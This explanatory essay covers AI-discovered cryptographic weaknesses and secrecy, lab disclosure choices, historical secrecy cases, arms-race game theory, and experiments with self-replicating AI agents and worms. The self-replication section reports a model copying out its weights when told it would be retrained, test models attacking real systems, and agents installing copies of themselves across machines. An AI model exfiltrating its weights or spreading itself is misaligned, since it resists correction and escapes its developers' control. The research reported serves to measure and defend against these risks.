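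Events partly support her view. Two companies independently found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months, though they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has already used up much of the American lead.

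A better argument for the pause is that it leaves nothing to steal, whereas keeping a discovery secret depends on security. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, and *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers. But a pause also leaves defenders without the result, so they won't know what to replace if a foreign laboratory makes the discovery first.

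Even a short delay could help a lot because replacement encryption already exists. In July, before the government's warning, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already moving to new systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Each month that the method stays secret gives other organisations more time to do the same. A delay doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, because whoever holds them can wait for the method and then read them.

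Defenders can also act without knowing how the attack works, as long as they know which encryption to remove. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA has issued guidance on this to operators of the government's most sensitive networks. But the guidance is public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, looked at which algorithms it flagged and inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Valsorda may be wrong, but any laboratory that wants to repeat the discovery now has a good idea of where to look.

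Soghoian, an independent security expert, is more worried about what the public doesn't know. He understands that the experts who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to guess how urgent the switch is, and a rushed switch can take important systems down. Outsiders also have neither code nor a proof with which to check the findings, so they have to trust the companies and the agencies. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can easily verify an attack that recovers keys within hours by running the code, but that verifying a subtler speed-up may take a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing.

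### What Anthropic and OpenAI showed their rivals

A month before the cryptography warning, Anthropic withheld evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had examined the company's internal evidence. Its main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

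The redacted evidence is a plausible information hazard, because if it showed which uses of AI had helped most, rivals could copy them. A company would also want to hide such evidence for commercial reasons, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart. The redactions make it harder to judge how dangerous the acceleration is, particularly as METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

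OpenAI made the opposite choice on November 22, when it published a record of its progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The record measures progress by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing major results in mathematics.

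In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the record shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. He judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this, and proposed the score as a common yardstick for developers. Outside the company, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) soon fitted two straight lines to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

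The record doesn't reveal how OpenAI achieved this, and rivals can't compare their own models on the same scale unless OpenAI shares the test text, which comes from its private code. But they did learn that improving pretraining still produces gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as rare evidence from a closed laboratory on that question. A competitor that had been unsure whether to spend more on pretraining now has a reason to do so, an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

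Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the record even though doing so hurt its own interests, and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that this was "More than Anthropic did!" On the evidence available, OpenAI's choice looks better for the public, which got a warning about the pace of progress while the methods stayed secret. But OpenAI cannot withdraw its record, while Anthropic can still publish what it redacted.

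### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise a similar silence shortly before the Second World War. German chemists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939. Szilard saw that if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would follow. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their measurements of those neutrons secret.

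*Scientists with a Secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how a single group ended the attempt at secrecy after a matter of weeks. In March, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The group declined to join the secrecy agreement, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons are released. The Americans then published their own results. That spring, German physicists wrote to their government about possible military uses of fission.

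A second attempt went better. In June 1940 two American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back sensitive ones until after the war. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so scientists could keep their claim to a discovery. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their papers on plutonium in 1941, and they were published in 1946.

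Historians disagree about how much American secrecy hindered Germany's atomic bomb project. In 1940 Szilard persuaded his colleagues not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. The German physicist Walther Bothe obtained a much less favourable result, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead. In the popular account, American secrecy helped prevent a German bomb by leaving Bothe's mistake uncorrected. Mark Walker (1989) argues in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* that German officials knew sufficiently pure graphite might work and chose heavy water largely because of the cost. If Walker is right, secrecy made much less difference. Germany's leaders also never committed resources on the American scale to a bomb, and publication alone would not have changed that.

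Ceasing to publish can also reveal that research has become secret. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. How much the letter mattered is disputed, because spies had already sent Moscow information about the British programme. But Flyorov's reasoning was sound, and a foreign laboratory could apply it to AI companies that suddenly stop publishing on a subject.

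### Bird flu, 2011–2012

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had each made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The editors delayed publication, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments.

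The plan was to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a practical way to do this. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and export controls and freedom-of-information laws complicated restricted sharing. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June, about half a year after the board objected.

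The pause in experiments lasted about a year, longer than the secrecy, and gave governments time to write new rules for reviewing such research. Scientists still argue about whether publication was worth the risk. Supporters said the results would help health workers recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics doubted this, because a mutation's effect can depend on the strain. The people watching for dangerous viruses wanted the same details an attacker would want, so the board could not share what they needed without risking its misuse. Defenders against the 2026 cryptographic weaknesses, by contrast, can manage with a list of what to replace.

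### How knowledge gets out without publication

The news that something is possible can be enough to set others working on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users and published little about how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its weights and a description of its method. Despite OpenAI's secrecy, a capable rival that knew the approach worked had produced a comparable model within four months. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so it is hard to know how much of R1 was independent rediscovery.

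A developer can imitate another company's model by training on its outputs, without understanding the original method. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this. A company can make such imitation harder by hiding the reasoning behind its model's answers, but it cannot sell a useful model without letting customers see its outputs.

Staff take knowledge with them too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on reasoning models. Employees who change jobs must not take documents, but they can hardly forget which ideas worked and which failed. California law also makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. The NSA's proposed clearances would limit how many people know a secret, but they could also exclude much of a company's staff, since AI companies employ many foreign experts. One of Reuters'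 sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

When an AI model makes the discovery, somebody else may be able to repeat it by asking a similar model the same question. Anthropic and OpenAI can block such requests on the models they host, but not on an open-weight model of equal ability. The best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by six months to a year, according to the estimate cited earlier. These findings came from unreleased models, so open-weight models may take somewhat longer to match them, and an attack might also take more computing power than most people can afford. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems off the affected encryption, and most of the organisations that rely on it have far fewer engineers.

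## Can a self-copying AI agent be stopped once it has spread?

Defenders would have a good chance of stopping a self-copying agent while it occupied only a few hundred machines, if they noticed it. If it spread to millions of cheap household devices, they could probably limit what it did but might never find every copy. These judgements are based on three sets of experiments from 2026 and on the history of computer worms, which are programs that spread between machines without human help. None of the researchers reported a self-copying AI agent outside a test.

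### What an agent needs to keep going

A self-copying agent has to keep finding resources, unlike a stored copy of a model. It needs another machine it can get into, with enough memory to run a model. It needs a working copy there, including both the weights and the software that lets the model give commands to a computer. The machine then has to stay switched on and connected, with an owner who doesn't notice the extra load. The copies also have to survive clean-up, either by escaping notice or by multiplying faster than defenders delete them.

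Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the problem similarly for RepliBench, a set of tests they published in 2025. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of replicating themselves at the time, though the models succeeded at many of the separate tasks.

Defenders can intervene at any of these points. An agent is easiest to stop when its model runs on a developer's servers, because the developer can disable every copy by closing the account. Agents that run on open-weight or stolen models are harder to stop.

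### Deliberate release and unprompted copying

A criminal group or an intelligence agency could release a self-copying agent on purpose, as both already do with ordinary worms. That agent would only need the ability to spread, while one that copied itself unprompted would also need some tendency to do so. If it ran on a leading hosted model, it would have to copy its weights off the developer's servers and find enough hardware to run them.

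The evidence for such a tendency is mixed, and much of it is from 2025 or earlier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an apparent chance to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. But the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, even though models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

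People could also release an agent by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the test environment was online, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Axios reported no self-copying, but a similar mistake during a replication experiment could let an agent copy itself onto real systems.

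These differences affect how people could reverse the spread. Someone who releases an agent can keep releasing improved versions unless police arrest them. An agent that spread unprompted would have nobody behind it to arrest, but also nobody to repair it. Before any spread, a developer can decline to give an agent access to the internet and to model weights, but defenders have no say in what an attacker releases.

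### Four machines in under three hours

Air and colleagues ran their experiments at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and published the results in May. In each run, they put an agent on one machine and told it to break into a second and set up a working AI model there. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The last number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.

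| Model | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores show how well they can copy a model, and Air and colleagues treat those scores as a preview of what open-weight models will be able to do when they catch up. Progress was fast, with only nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

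Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. Fine-tuning can remove such refusals from an open-weight model.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could go on to make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first machine, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. An agent with only one attempt at each stage would therefore complete all three about one time in a thousand, though a real agent could keep trying. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different security flaw each time. It did this in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers ended the experiment there, with the last copy still working.

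The researchers deliberately made the targets weak. Each had one easily exploited flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where a real attacker would rarely find them. Each also had the expensive graphics chips that large models run on, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle to a real outbreak.

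### A worm on a mixed network

Many machines on a company's network can't run a large model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether an AI worm could still spread through such a network. They built an isolated network of 33 servers, workstations and small connected devices, and gave each a common real-world weakness. Their worm ran an open-weight model on the graphics chips of machines it had taken over, and copies on weaker devices sent their prompts to those machines.

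In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70 percent) and installed copies of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit can stop it. This worm worked out an attack for each machine it encountered, so patching one flaw would leave other routes open. It read published warnings about three flaws disclosed after its model had finished training, and exploited them. Defenders could still have severely weakened the worm by finding the machines with graphics chips, because the copies on weaker devices depended on those machines.

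These results could overstate or understate the danger. Guan and colleagues put a weakness on every machine, which made spreading easier than on a well-kept network. But they also left out anything that would help the worm hide and built in features to contain it, precautions a criminal would not take.

### Fifteen TV boxes

Data-centre chips are scarce and their owners monitor them, so a worm that needed them could run in few places. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

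*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split one of Google's open-weight models, with 26 billion weights, across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand English words an hour. In a separate test, a model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

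The team also tested whether a model could spread across a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from Zhipu, reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had left the devices unlocked and called the result an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the team had removed some security steps.

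Models of 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. So the models that might fit on cheap devices could not yet spread reliably, and the one that did spread was much larger. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and small replicators could follow soon after.

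Saxton's own test, on a much smaller scale, also suggests that reliability is now a bigger obstacle than hardware, though he tested only one model for one evening. He ran a model with one billion weights on the small computer that controls some of his home, and it wrote faster than he could read. But when he gave it a list of three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list.

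### How fast defenders would have to work

Zhou and Freeman say only that a replicator on household devices might have "a doubling time of days". Suppose it is four days. Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and *d* the rate at which defenders remove copies. The number of copies after *t* days is then

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*).

With no removals, the number of copies doubles in four days if *b* = ln 2 / 4 ≈ 0.173 per day. The average copy survives for 1/*d* days. The population shrinks only if *d* is greater than *b*, so copies must survive for less than 1/0.173, or about 5.8 days, on average. If they last longer than that, the average copy makes more than one new copy before it is removed.

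One copy would become only 128 after four weeks, but more than a million after 80 days. If copies survived for ten days on average, the population would still grow, reaching a million in about 190 days. If defenders cut the average to five days, just under the limit, the population would shrink, but a million copies would take about 17 months to disappear. If they cut it to two days, the copies would be gone in six weeks.

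Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, and few households ever check their TV box. Even a quick response on most machines might not be enough. If defenders cleaned nine out of ten machines within two days but the rest stayed infected for 60, the average infection would last 7.8 days and the number of copies would still grow.

The limit is always about 1.44 times the doubling time, so it depends heavily on the assumed doubling time of four days. With a doubling time of a week, defenders would have about ten days. Guan and colleagues' worm went from one machine to about 21 in a week, which implies a doubling time of roughly a day and a half and a limit of just over two days. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. Defenders would have about an hour if the agents could keep up that pace, which would require finding a suitable machine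 every time.

The calculation leaves out several things that would help defenders. The worm would run out of vulnerable machines. A software update or a block by an internet provider could remove many copies at once. If each copy were spread over 15 machines, one owner unplugging a machine might disable the whole copy. The worm could also die out early by chance. If copies survive ten days on average, a single initial copy and all its descendants have a 58 percent chance (*d*/*b*) of dying out, although whoever released it could try again.

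Other omitted factors would help the worm. It may reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned, as Mirai did after taking over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could catch it again within minutes if the owner had not changed the password. An AI worm might also switch methods when defenders blocked one, so *b* might not fall as much as they expected.

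### What happened with earlier worms

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. On the first day a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. This turned out to be a kill switch. The worm shut itself down wherever it could reach the address, which stopped most of its spread within hours.

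Registering the address worked only because WannaCry's makers had left the switch in, and it did not recover anyone's files. Other versions kept circulating, and in August 2018, more than a year later, one of them halted production at several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw two months before the original outbreak.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, had no such switch. It infected millions of Windows computers, again after Microsoft had published a patch. Infected computers checked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. A coalition of technology companies, researchers and internet registries took control of those addresses, which largely cut the worm's makers off from the infected machines. This required cooperation among registries in more than a hundred countries and territories.

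Removing Conficker from infected computers went much worse. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, even though the attackers had abandoned the worm. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the paper found no visible effect from them.

Leftover copies of Conficker did little harm because they needed instructions that never came. An AI worm would carry the model that determines its next actions, so the remaining copies could keep attacking other machines even after being cut off from the worm's makers. Defenders would have to block traffic between infected devices or clean them one by one, and the cleaning would probably go on for years, as it did with Conficker.

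Internet providers are probably best placed to do the blocking. According to Stanciuc, the Anthropic team thinks providers could spot large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate and quarantine the affected customers. Those households might lose their connection until they removed the infected device, and many wouldn't know which one it was. The manufacturer of a $55 box may never issue a fix. Providers in many countries would also have to act, or the worm would survive wherever they didn't.

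### How worried to be

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. Worms have been taking over household devices for years. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) stresses the "significant challenges" that Anthropic's experiment revealed in building an AI worm.

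Sceptics can also point out that the worm would gain little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes, grew to over two million machines. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which would rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. An attacker with a modest budget could rent the chips instead. Stolen devices would still appeal to someone who wanted computing power that no company could switch off, and an agent spreading unprompted might have no other source.

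An AI worm would also be easy to notice. WannaCry was a few megabytes, whereas a model with 26 billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. A TV box that sends such a file to a stranger's TV box is easy to tell from one that is playing a film. On servers that companies use for AI, large model files are normal traffic, and Air and colleagues warn that an agent's copying could blend in. But those servers are expensive, so their owners have reason to notice if somebody else uses them. For now, an agent could generally hide longest on less powerful machines, where it could do the least, but it will be able to do more on them as small models improve.

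The objection that researchers chose weak targets is strong for well-defended company servers but weaker for household devices, because Kimwolf's growth shows that millions of them are easy to break into. The lack of a confirmed case in the wild is only weak evidence so far, because Anthropic estimated that in October small models were still months short of the necessary ability. If capable small models circulate for several years and no such worm appears, the sceptics will have a much better argument.

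ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Making devices harder to infect helps even if some copies survive, because it lowers *b*, the rate at which copies reproduce. If better security halved *b*, the average copy could survive for 11.5 days instead of 5.8 without the population growing. Manufacturers can do much of this work before anyone releases a worm, by selling devices that are secure when first plugged in.

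## When does an arms race in AI become hard to leave?

A government or company that is racing to build AI can stop by cancelling its next training run, with no copies to track down. The race becomes hard to leave when each side expects to do worse by stopping than by continuing, whatever the other does, or when neither can check whether the other has stopped.

It isn't always obvious who is racing. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders offers a test based on three years at OpenAI. You are racing if you do something that would otherwise be bad for other people and justify it by arguing that the world is better off if you win than if your rival does. By this test, a company can be racing even if its speed doesn't affect anyone else's.

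### How a race posture hardens

The most visible reason companies stay in an arms race is the money they have already spent. A company that has paid for a data centre can train another model fairly cheaply, but if it stops, it still bears the cost of the data centre. It can recover some of that money by using the same chips to run existing models for paying customers. Past spending makes leaving hardest when the investment pays off only if the company's next model beats everyone else's.

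Institutions can outlast their original purpose. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else stayed, and the project went on to supply the bombs used against Japan. Saunders argues that people who have put years into building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. He wants an organisation in a race to write down in advance when it would stop, such as when its lead is so large that it has no need to go faster.

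An arms race also becomes harder to leave because rivals react to each other. When one government builds huge data centres, a rival can't tell whether that government hopes to dominate or only fears falling behind, so the rival builds its own. The first government then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. If it later wants to leave the race, the rival will still have its data centres and research staff.

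Waiting can also destroy the means of checking an agreement, perhaps within a few years. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors can monitor it by counting chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this advantage may not last, because the hardware is spreading and the supply chain may become less concentrated. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips.

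Leaders' promises to win also make an arms race politically harder to leave. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the political scientist James Fearon (1994) showed how leaders who publicly commit themselves in a crisis lose support at home if they back down. A president who has promised to win the AI race would face the same problem. A public promise to stop under certain conditions can instead make it embarrassing to continue once those conditions are met.

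### A game with two players

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build a powerful AI system and holding back. The table shows what one country gets, depending on what the other does.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, but a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If *p* is the probability that the other holds back, then holding back has an expected value of 4*p* and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is two thirds or more. A country that is only 60 percent sure its rival will hold back will race, because the expected value of racing is 2.6 and that of holding back is 2.4. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

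These payoffs include the full cost of racing. Now suppose each country has already spent 1.5 of that cost on data centres with no other use. Neither can recover the money, so only the remaining costs matter to the decision. Counted from this point, racing yields 4.5 if the other country holds back and 3.5 if both race, while holding back still yields 4 if the other does the same and 0 if it races. Racing is now better whatever the other country does, even though both would still prefer mutual restraint, at 4 each, to a race at 3.5 each. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone can't secure restraint because a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would race anyway.

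Both countries race because they correctly ignore what they have already spent, so neither is committing the sunk cost fallacy. Leaders who also wanted to justify past spending would be even harder to stop.

The change is gradual at first. If each country has spent an amount *c*, holding back makes sense only if the probability that the rival will too is at least (2 + *c*)/3. After spending 0.5, a country needs to be five-sixths sure of its rival, and after spending 1 it needs to be certain. Spending 1 is therefore the commitment point in this game, and a country could pass it well before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once both have spent more than 2, they do better by racing than by mutual restraint, and wouldn't want even a perfectly enforced agreement.

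Both countries will race even if only one has spent the money. If the first has spent 1.5 and the second nothing, the first will race whatever the second does. The second can see this, so it will race too, because it gets 2 if it races and 0 if it doesn't.

Before the commitment point, reassurance and inspection can be enough, since the only problem is a low *p*. After it, the countries have to make racing less attractive. They could impose a penalty of more than 0.5 for racing, or find another use for the data centres that recovers enough of their cost. Either would make restraint the better reply to restraint again. The countries would still need inspection to know when to impose the penalty.

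Countries in a real arms race choose many times, and each can watch what the other does and respond, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. They also don't know the payoffs. A government that thinks a race might end in catastrophe for everyone should value winning much less than one that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much care teams take when they race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

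A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ*, the trailing team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Overtaking gives it a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, which makes *Δ*/*e* the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity would cut the risk to 20 percent.

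Surprisingly, in this model, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, then face a 50 percent risk of disaster. If they can see each other's capabilities, the average gap between them is one third, so the average risk rises to 67 percent. When nobody knows the capabilities, adding teams also raises the risk, and four such teams would each choose a safety level of one quarter.

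This seems to conflict only partly with Saunders, who tells racers to keep accurate intelligence so that they don't race their "own shadow". In the two-team example, information makes a close race more dangerous, but it lowers the risk whenever the gap turns out to be more than half, which happens a quarter of the time, because the leader learns that it is far ahead. The model covers only information about capability. Its teams can't make promises, so it leaves out information about whether a rival is keeping one, which would have a different effect.

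Several other assumptions make the race look worse than a real one might be. The model assumes that one winner takes everything, that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and that teams choose only once. In practice, some safety work makes a product more useful, and a company that runs into trouble can change course. But the model is optimistic in assuming that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Developers who underestimate the danger might neglect safety even with a comfortable lead.

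### The first hydrogen bomb test

In 1952, the United States had a chance to pause before an irreversible step. President Truman had announced in 1950 that the country would work on a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. Engineers were preparing the first full test for November 1, 1952. A State Department panel on disarmament, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, suggested postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test such a bomb.

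Such an agreement would not have needed inspectors, because each country could detect so large an explosion from far away. Neither could rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, so a ban on tests would have largely served as a ban on the weapon. The panel also thought the United States had enough ordinary atomic bombs to wait safely. The test was due three days before a presidential election, so the new president would inherit a decision he'd had no part in.

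Senior officials rejected the idea. Truman would reportedly have welcomed a technical reason to delay until after the election, but he didn't order a delay, and the test went ahead on schedule. It destroyed a Pacific island with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary and later became national security adviser, argued in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb* (1982) that the government had passed up a real opportunity. The historian Barton Bernstein was much more doubtful, and his *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989) stresses how little room Cold War politics left for a deal in either Washington or Moscow. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, also wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American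 restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Bernstein is probably right that an agreement in 1952 was unlikely. But Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died that March, four months after the test. A short delay would have let new leaders on both sides consider an agreement. Nobody knows whether they would have reached one, since both had large weapons programmes and advisers who wanted to continue. Still, the United States would have lost little by waiting a few months, and it could not undo the test afterwards.

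### Missiles with several warheads

Around 1970 the superpowers lost a means of verification. Engineers had found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target (MIRV, or "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles"). The United States began flight tests in August 1968, and arms control talks with the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic nuclear weapons. The resolution had begun as a call to halt MIRV tests.

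Testing was the best thing to limit, because radars and ships could observe a missile releasing its warheads in flight. Satellites could later count missile silos, but not how many warheads each nose cone held. Once a country had thoroughly tested a missile with several warheads, its rival would have to assume that any missile of that type might carry several.

Each government proposed a ban that suited its own position. The Americans, who were well into their tests, proposed banning tests and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets had not yet tested such a system and proposed banning production and deployment but not tests, so they could catch up. Neither accepted the other's plan. The United States began deploying the missiles in June 1970, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1973. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser at the time, said in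 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

The failure made limits harder to verify, but they were still possible. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its type had been flight-tested with them. The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors look at missiles directly, and by 2014 the United States had cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each. A test ban in 1970 might have prevented the verification problem, which instead took more than twenty years and far more intrusive inspections to bring under control.

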